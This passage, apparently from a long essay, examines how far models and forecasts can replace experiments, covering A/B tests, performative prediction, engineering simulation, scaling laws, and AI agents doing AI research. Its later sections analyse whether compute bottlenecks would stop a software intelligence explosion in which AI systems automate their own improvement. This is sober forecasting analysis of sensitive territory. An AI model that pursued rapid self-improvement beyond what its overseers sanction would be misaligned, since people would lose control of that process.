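A simple model shows how much regret such forecasts leave. Suppose a health agency can send one of 20 messages whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best message will be about 1.87 points better than a typical one. If forecasts and effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, picking the message with the highest forecast gains r times as much on average. With a correlation of 0.85, the agency gains 1.59 points and falls 0.28 short of the best choice. With a correlation of 0.4, it gains 0.75 and falls 1.12 short. The 0.85 correlation may overstate how well GPT-4 can choose among similar messages, because that correlation combines experiments on many different subjects.

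Overestimating every effect by the same factor doesn't change which message looks best, but it can lead to a bad decision about whether to send any message. If a campaign has to change behaviour by 1.5 points to be worth its cost, a forecast of 2 points will make it look worthwhile even though the true effect is only 1 point.

Other tests suggest where the predictions are weakest. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Models of cells also had trouble predicting interactions. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had GPT-4 choose among possible findings from 276 field experiments, which test people in everyday settings. It was right about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender or those done outside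 Western countries, according to *Simulating Public Opinion*. The experiments were published, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the results.

Training on experimental data can improve a general-purpose model's predictions of human behaviour. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better than the original model's did. As with learned priors, this improvement depended on data from earlier experiments.

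### Simulated participants

Several research groups have tried to simulate particular people by giving a language model each person's earlier answers or an interview with them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a large 2025 study of these "digital twins", found that a twin's answers correlated only 0.20 on average with the real person's. It also found that the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal data, relied on stereotypes, and were more rational than the people they represented.

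An earlier study that used two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people had better results. Its twins predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers when asked again. The amount of personal data and the type of question may explain some of the difference. In September 2026, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported that twins still didn't reproduce the views of the people they represented.

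Even weak predictions can make a real experiment slightly smaller. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies how to use a model's predictions as extra measurements in an experiment on people. As a rule of thumb, if the predictions correlate with people's answers at r and cost almost nothing, the number of participants needed for the same precision falls by a fraction of about r². A correlation of 0.20 saves about 4% of participants, and a correlation of 0.7 saves about half. Because the experiment still measures real people, a poor model makes it less efficient but doesn't bias the result.

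Replacing the participants altogether requires much stronger assumptions. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, use a model's answer the way medical researchers use an early sign of a later benefit. Researchers can use past human data to predict human answers from the model's, but only if the model's answers capture everything about the treatment that affects people. The cholesterol results for torcetrapib failed this condition because they missed the drug's other effects on the body. Persson and colleagues offer a test that can show when the condition is false, but it also needs some human results.

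### What experts don't know about their own websites

Online product tests directly measure how much experts still have to learn by trial. In an A/B test, a company shows one version of a page to randomly chosen users and another to the rest, then compares how the two groups behave. Companies usually test ideas that their staff expect to work.

Most of these ideas don't work. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they targeted, a third had no detectable effect on it and a third made it worse. Bing (2013) attributed the lower success rate at Microsoft's search engine to earlier improvements. Ronny Kohavi later told AB Tasty, a company that sells testing software, that only 20 of 250 ideas for improving Airbnb's search had succeeded. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) lists similar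 or lower success rates for Netflix, Google and Booking.com.

These figures measure how uncertain experts are about the changes they think are worth testing, not how much they know about their customers overall. Companies don't test what they already know, such as that customers prefer a website that loads, and once a company has used its best ideas, only harder questions are left. Some of the ideas that made no detectable difference may also have helped a little.

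To see how much a better forecaster could save, suppose a third of ideas raise revenue by 1%, a third do nothing and a third lower it by 1%. A company that adopts every idea gains nothing on average. One that tests them all accurately and keeps the winners gains 0.33% per idea. One that skips testing and adopts whatever a forecaster recommends gains 0.17% per idea, half as much, if the forecaster can tell good ideas from bad ones 75% of the time.

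The evidence that language models can forecast this well is mixed. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could predict the winners of 330 real tests from screenshots. The new version had won 76% of the time in the collection of tests used, so always choosing it would have looked quite accurate. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.14. It scored 0.11 on the tests with statistically significant results, which is too low to rule out chance, and a more expensive model did no better. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells this kind of evaluation, so it had little incentive to report poor results.

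It is unclear whether Gemini's more confident predictions were better. When Dooskin kept only the predictions on which most of Gemini's repeated attempts agreed, about half the total, the score on significant tests rose to 0.31. But on new tests, the 33 predictions on which every attempt agreed scored slightly below zero, though 33 is too few to be conclusive. In a separate comparison, 15 human experts agreed fairly well with one another but did no better than chance, so forecasters who agreed could all be wrong in the same way, as in the Fragile Families Challenge.

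Studies of simulated shoppers report more encouraging results. *SimGym* (2026) claims that AI agents browsing two versions of an online shop can reliably predict the results of A/B tests. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated customers based on real shopping records correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 75% to 80% of cases. That study used only 40 tests, and 30 correct predictions out of 40 are consistent with a true success rate between about 60% and 86%. The shopping records may also have given the model information that screenshots don't contain. The paper recommends using the simulations to decide which ideas to test first.

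The regret from these website tests is small. If half of a company's users see a version that lowers revenue by 1% for two weeks, the company loses about 0.02% of a year's revenue. Experts can therefore be very uncertain in a field where resolving the uncertainty costs little. A government considering a pension reform may be just as uncertain, but it can't try ten versions and keep the best.

### When the model changes what it predicts

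The bandits in earlier examples give the same average rewards whatever the agent believes or plans, but people respond to policies and predictions. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that economists couldn't judge a new policy from statistical patterns observed under an old one, since people would change their decisions once they expected the rules to change. This argument is now called the Lucas critique, and the government in Sargent's account of inflation made the mistake it describes.

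Rivals cause the same problem. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them 6 each. Both charge 10 and sell 100 a day, for a daily profit of 400. One shop has often cut its price to 9 for a single day, which its rival ignored, and it knows the exact effect: its sales rise to 140 and its profit to 420. It therefore lowers its price to 9 permanently. The rival now matches the cut, and each shop sells 105 a day for a profit of 315.

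The shop's model was right about every past sale, but it failed when a permanent price cut gave the rival a reason to respond. Another one-day test would have seemed to confirm the mistaken prediction, so even an experiment can mislead if it is too small for others to react to. The shop might have avoided the mistake by studying how its rival had responded to permanent price cuts elsewhere.

The usual measure of regret can also miss such losses, because it compares the agent's reward with what another action would have earned if everyone else had behaved the same. With the rival now charging 9, going back to 10 would leave the shop with 65 sales and a profit of 260, so by this measure it has no regret about charging 9. But if it had never cut its price, both shops would still be earning 400. In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed measuring "policy regret", which accounts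 for how others would have responded to the alternative. The shop's policy regret is 85 a day. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret falls to zero if an opponent may react to everything the agent has done. Some algorithms can guarantee this if the opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent actions.

A prediction can change the outcome even without a rival. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Suppose a road usually takes 34 minutes to drive, and an app starts publishing this as its forecast. Some drivers avoid the road, so the drive takes less than 34 minutes. The app then publishes the latest actual time as its next forecast. The table compares a mild reaction, where each extra minute in the forecast shortens the drive by half a minute, with a strong one, where it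 shortens the drive by a minute and a half.

| Day | Forecast, mild reaction | Actual time | Forecast, strong reaction | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 28 | 34 | 24 |
| 2 | 28 | 31 | 24 | 39 |
| 3 | 31 | 29.5 | 39 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 30.25 | 16.5 | 50.25 |

In both cases, a forecast of 30 minutes would come true. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, meaning that the model is the best fit for the data that result from using it. With the mild reaction, the app reaches this forecast by retraining on new data, but with the strong reaction, retraining makes its errors grow. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the model's effect on the data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the analysis to models with strong effects, assuming that part of the outcome, such as the quality of a recommended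 product, doesn't depend on the model.

Several predictors can also influence one another. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey of the field, describes conditions under which they stabilize when all of them retrain at once. It also covers models in which inaccurate predictions make people stop trusting the predictor.

An app that knew how drivers react wouldn't need this trial and error. For the mild reaction, the actual time is 45 minutes minus half the forecast, so the app could calculate that 30 minutes is the only forecast that comes true. Knowledge of people is therefore still useful under the Lucas critique, but it has to include how they will respond to the agent's own action. The agent may learn little about that from records made before it existed. For example, people may react differently to a policy when they learn that an AI designed it.

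### Forecasting and choosing

The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with people on ForecastBench, a set of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

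In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). If the trend continued, it expected models to catch up around the end of 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved greatly since then, so the superforecasters' lead may already be gone. If models do match superforecasters, that wouldn't by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people.

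Even an excellent forecaster may give bad advice, because most forecasting questions are about what will happen, not what an action would change. Suppose a recession threatens in 20 years out of 100. The central bank cuts interest rates sharply in 18 of those years and in 2 of the other 80. A sharp cut prevents a threatened recession half the time, and without one the recession always happens. Recessions then occur in 9 of the 20 years with a sharp cut (45%), but in only 2 of the 80 years without one (2.5%).

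A forecaster who knew only the bank's decision could give exactly these probabilities and be perfectly calibrated. But a bank that took them as advice and stopped cutting rates would have 20 recessions instead of 11. The forecaster needs to know why the bank cuts rates, just as someone analysing drug records needs to know why doctors prescribed the drug.

Forecasts of randomised experiments, such as those Hewitt and colleagues studied, are a better test of the skill a planner needs, because the researchers assign treatments at random. But these experiments cover only treatments that somebody could randomise, and a survey message is unlikely to make a rival change its prices or a government rewrite its laws.

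## Engineering and AI research

Engineers usually know the physical laws behind their designs, and AI researchers can often test an idea using only computing time. If good models can replace trials anywhere, it should be in these fields.

### Aircraft, warheads and robots

Physicists have had the equations for airflow since the nineteenth century, but no computer can follow every eddy around a whole aircraft. Aerodynamic simulations therefore approximate turbulence using constants fitted to wind-tunnel measurements. The approximations are good enough to eliminate most poor designs. Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for its 767 around 1980, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. The 787 still needed about 15,000 hours in wind tunnels, followed by test flights and a test that bent the wings of a full-size airframe.

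Most of the remaining surprises came at the extremes. Simulations are reliable for cruising flight but less so near a stall, when air stops flowing smoothly over the wing. In early 2016, test pilots found that Boeing's 737 MAX handled worse than expected near a low-speed stall. Boeing extended the plane's MCAS software to correct this, and the software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Models of an aircraft's structure have also been slightly wrong. In a 2006 test, the Airbus A380's wing broke about 3% short of its target load. In 2009, a load test damaged the join between the 787's wings and body. Boeing's model hadn't predicted the damage, and the repair helped delay the first flight by about six months.

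Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because the United States stopped test explosions after September 1992, having carried out 1,054. Its weapons laboratories now assess the arsenal every year with the help of supercomputer simulations, which scientists check against records of the old tests. The laboratories also take weapons apart to look for ageing, and run experiments in which plutonium never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. At the 1980s rate of about 15 tests a year, the country would have held about 450 more in the three decades after 1992. Many of the old tests were for new designs, though, and upkeep alone would have needed far fewer.

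Simulation works here partly because the laboratories mostly use it for designs that have already been tested. It did much worse at the National Ignition Facility, a large laser in California that is part of the same programme. Simulations had suggested that the laser could make a fuel capsule release more fusion energy than the laser delivered. Managers aimed to do this by 2012, but the energy released by then was many times too low. Scientists succeeded only in December 2022, after a decade of further experiments.

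Robots can practise in a simulator almost without limit, since dropping an object there does no damage. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a block to requested positions, using about 100 years of simulated practice. OpenAI randomly varied the simulator's friction, weights and other properties so that the hand had to cope with many slightly different worlds. The hand averaged about 43 successful turns in a row in simulation, out of a maximum of 50, but only about 19 in reality. When OpenAI trained it in a single fixed simulation, the real hand averaged about one turn. A later version practised for the equivalent of 13,000 years and could solve a Rubik's cube, but it succeeded only 20% of the time with the hardest scrambles.

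A little real data can reduce this gap if it concerns the part of the simulator that is wrong. Researchers at ETH Zurich had trouble simulating the motors of a four-legged robot called ANYmal. In 2019, they reported recording the real motors for less than four minutes and training a neural network to imitate them. With this network in the simulator, the robot learned within hours to run 25% faster than its previous record.

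### Small runs as prior knowledge

AI researchers face a similar problem, because training a leading model can take three months or more and a company can't try many versions at full size. Instead, they train small models and fit formulas called scaling laws to the results. These formulas usually predict a larger model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text.

Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls by 20% each time computing power rises tenfold. Researchers could discover this from four training runs using 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computing power, then predict that a run using a million units would have about half the avoidable loss of the 1,000-unit run. The four small runs together would use about 0.1% as much computing power as the large one. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing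 power as GPT-4.

Researchers can also use small models to choose settings for large ones. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each step of training. The best rate normally shifts as a network gets wider, because the combined effect of each change grows with the number of connections. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI published a way to rescale a network so that this effect stays about the same at any width. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning used about 7% as much computation as one full training run.

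Both methods save experiments because researchers already know something about how small and large models are related, much as the earlier seller knew that demand followed a straight line. The savings are only as reliable as that knowledge. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded from a scaling law that a company with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should both grow about 3.2 times, which meant that companies had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Its model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as its earlier model Gopher and took about the same computing power to train, but was clearly better.

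*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research that traced this disagreement partly to the small size of the early experiments. It also cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

A correct prediction of a model's loss may not show what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that, more often than not, performance on particular tasks doesn't follow a predictable scaling law. Some abilities appear suddenly, and others get worse before they get better. A pattern that holds in one experimental setup may not hold in another. The data came from only two earlier projects, and better measurement might reveal more regular patterns.

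Small experiments can also lead researchers to discard good ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining, the main stage of training, has improved 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, those rates would compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. If the estimate is right, some of the most valuable ideas look unimpressive until somebody tries them in a large model.

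### More researchers, the same chips

The dispute over a software intelligence explosion depends heavily on how much small experiments reveal. In this scenario, AI systems automate AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Sceptics object that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips.

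Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. A taxi company can't make up for missing cars by hiring drivers, so its elasticity is close to zero. If the elasticity between researchers and computing power is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits the speed of progress, however many researchers there are, but if it is 1 or more, there is no such limit.

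Tom Davidson of Forethought works through an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* It uses a standard formula from economics:

speed of progress = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour and K is computing power, both set to 1 at today's level, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is −0.2, the elasticity is about 0.83. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves a speed of (½)^(−5), or 32. So even unlimited labour would speed up progress only about 30-fold. The table gives the speed of progress for other values, compared with today's:

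| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The research organisation Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would imply a ceiling of about 6. According to Davidson, estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100. These ceilings limit the speed of progress, not capability. At 32 times today's speed, ten years of progress would take less than four months. But ideas also get harder to find, so progress would start to slow after reaching its maximum speed.

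Davidson thinks the elasticity estimates from other industries are probably too low for AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and he would have to extrapolate to changes of a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Factories have no equivalent of running a smaller experiment or stopping a hopeless one early. He considers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely, in which case a shortage of chips would matter little at first and a great deal later. The table partly supports this, although the results for 0.83 and 1 already differ threefold with 1,000 times the labour.

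His other main argument is that researchers need experiments rather than chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better software doesn't provide more of those. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size, but progress in algorithms didn't slow down as a result.

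A commenter on the essay pointed out a more basic problem, that the formula's answer depends on the starting point. A company might have today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. By the same calculation, with an elasticity of about 0.7, billions of superintelligent researchers could make Bob's company only a few times faster. This is absurd, since real companies already progress much faster than Bob would. The formula is useful only if we know how short of chips or labour companies are today, and the example assumes without evidence that the two matter equally.

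Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40% even with these bottlenecks. He defined it as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

### Two estimates and how to improve them

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. This would mean that extra researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips.

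They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make AI research like the taxi company.

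The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and they are weak, with only 27 annual observations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as the computing used for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate. Epoch AI has since estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant from year to year, but nobody knows whether it was.

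Their model also shows why extrapolation matters. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the full size, the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. A one-off gain doesn't change whether an explosion is possible in their model, because progress eventually uses it up. Continual improvement at extrapolating might change it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they have to.

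Even an elasticity of 1 may not be high enough for progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that each doubling of research effort has led to 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of software efficiency, depending on the field. If this figure is above 1, progress would accelerate after full automation if nothing else held it back. But with an elasticity of exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition multiplies the figure by labour's share of research input. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the input, the range falls to 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows.

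Experiments could settle some of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary the labour and computing power they give teams, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. The answers might reveal little about the elasticity, because in Davidson's formula doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1, a difference few managers could detect. The difference becomes large only when labour grows tenfold or more, which is much easier to arrange with AI agents than with people.

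*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power between activities. It warns that companies may classify the same work differently, and that they would consider the figures sensitive because competitors could learn from them. Without such data, some models leave out limits on computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, studies when AI labour can replace human labour but not whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process.

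Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough calculation that doesn't need the elasticity. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point gained on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. The company's models gained about 16 points between early 2025 and spring 2026, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the staff's own impressions. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so it could later reach 15%.

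### Choosing experiments

Researchers with enough computing power to run many experiments still need skill to learn much from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately. It gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. The tested model could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each run had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts served as the standard.

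The score measures how much computing power good choices save. A model that reaches the expert's result in 20 hours instead of 40 scores 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with an uncertainty range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 on average, while the experts' cost about $9,100, mostly because of the experts' pay. The leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

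Skill at choosing experiments could raise the ceiling on the speed of progress in Davidson's formula, because it has the same effect as having more chips. Adding researchers can't raise that ceiling. If a score of 2.3 carried over to research on the largest models, a ceiling of 32 would become about 74. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the score may not carry over, because their problems needed only one chip and gave quick, clear feedback.

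They also tested whether models could predict an experiment's result before it was run. This directly tests a world model, since a researcher who already knows the result can skip the experiment. The test used 1,173 experiments from four of the problems, and the models could see earlier results from the same run. The simplest method, which repeats the last score, had an average error of 0.61. Random variation between runs would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it around October 2030, but a smooth trend over a few years is weak evidence about the remaining errors, which may be the hardest to remove.

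The models had other weaknesses. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance in their first experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions.

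Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a much less well-defined task. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 for its own model use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed its work.

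The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Rothschild's seller makes the same mistake by giving up on the better price after a few unlucky trials. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human authors later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

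Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain these failures. Another run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had similar problems, but it used up the money in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas before it tested any on a large scale.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the reviewers had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some members of their team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They have published most of the agents' work so that others can judge it. Newer models may do better. In August 2026, Anthropic's models did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, according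 to the company's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite.

Opus 4.8 also took Jaffe and Sherburn's test and scored 0.84, close to the best human experts. So the model could choose experiments well when it had a score to improve, but did badly when it had to decide for itself what counted as a good answer. Jaffe and Sherburn found a milder version of this when they hid the scoring rule for four of their problems. The score of Opus 5.0, a newer model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.
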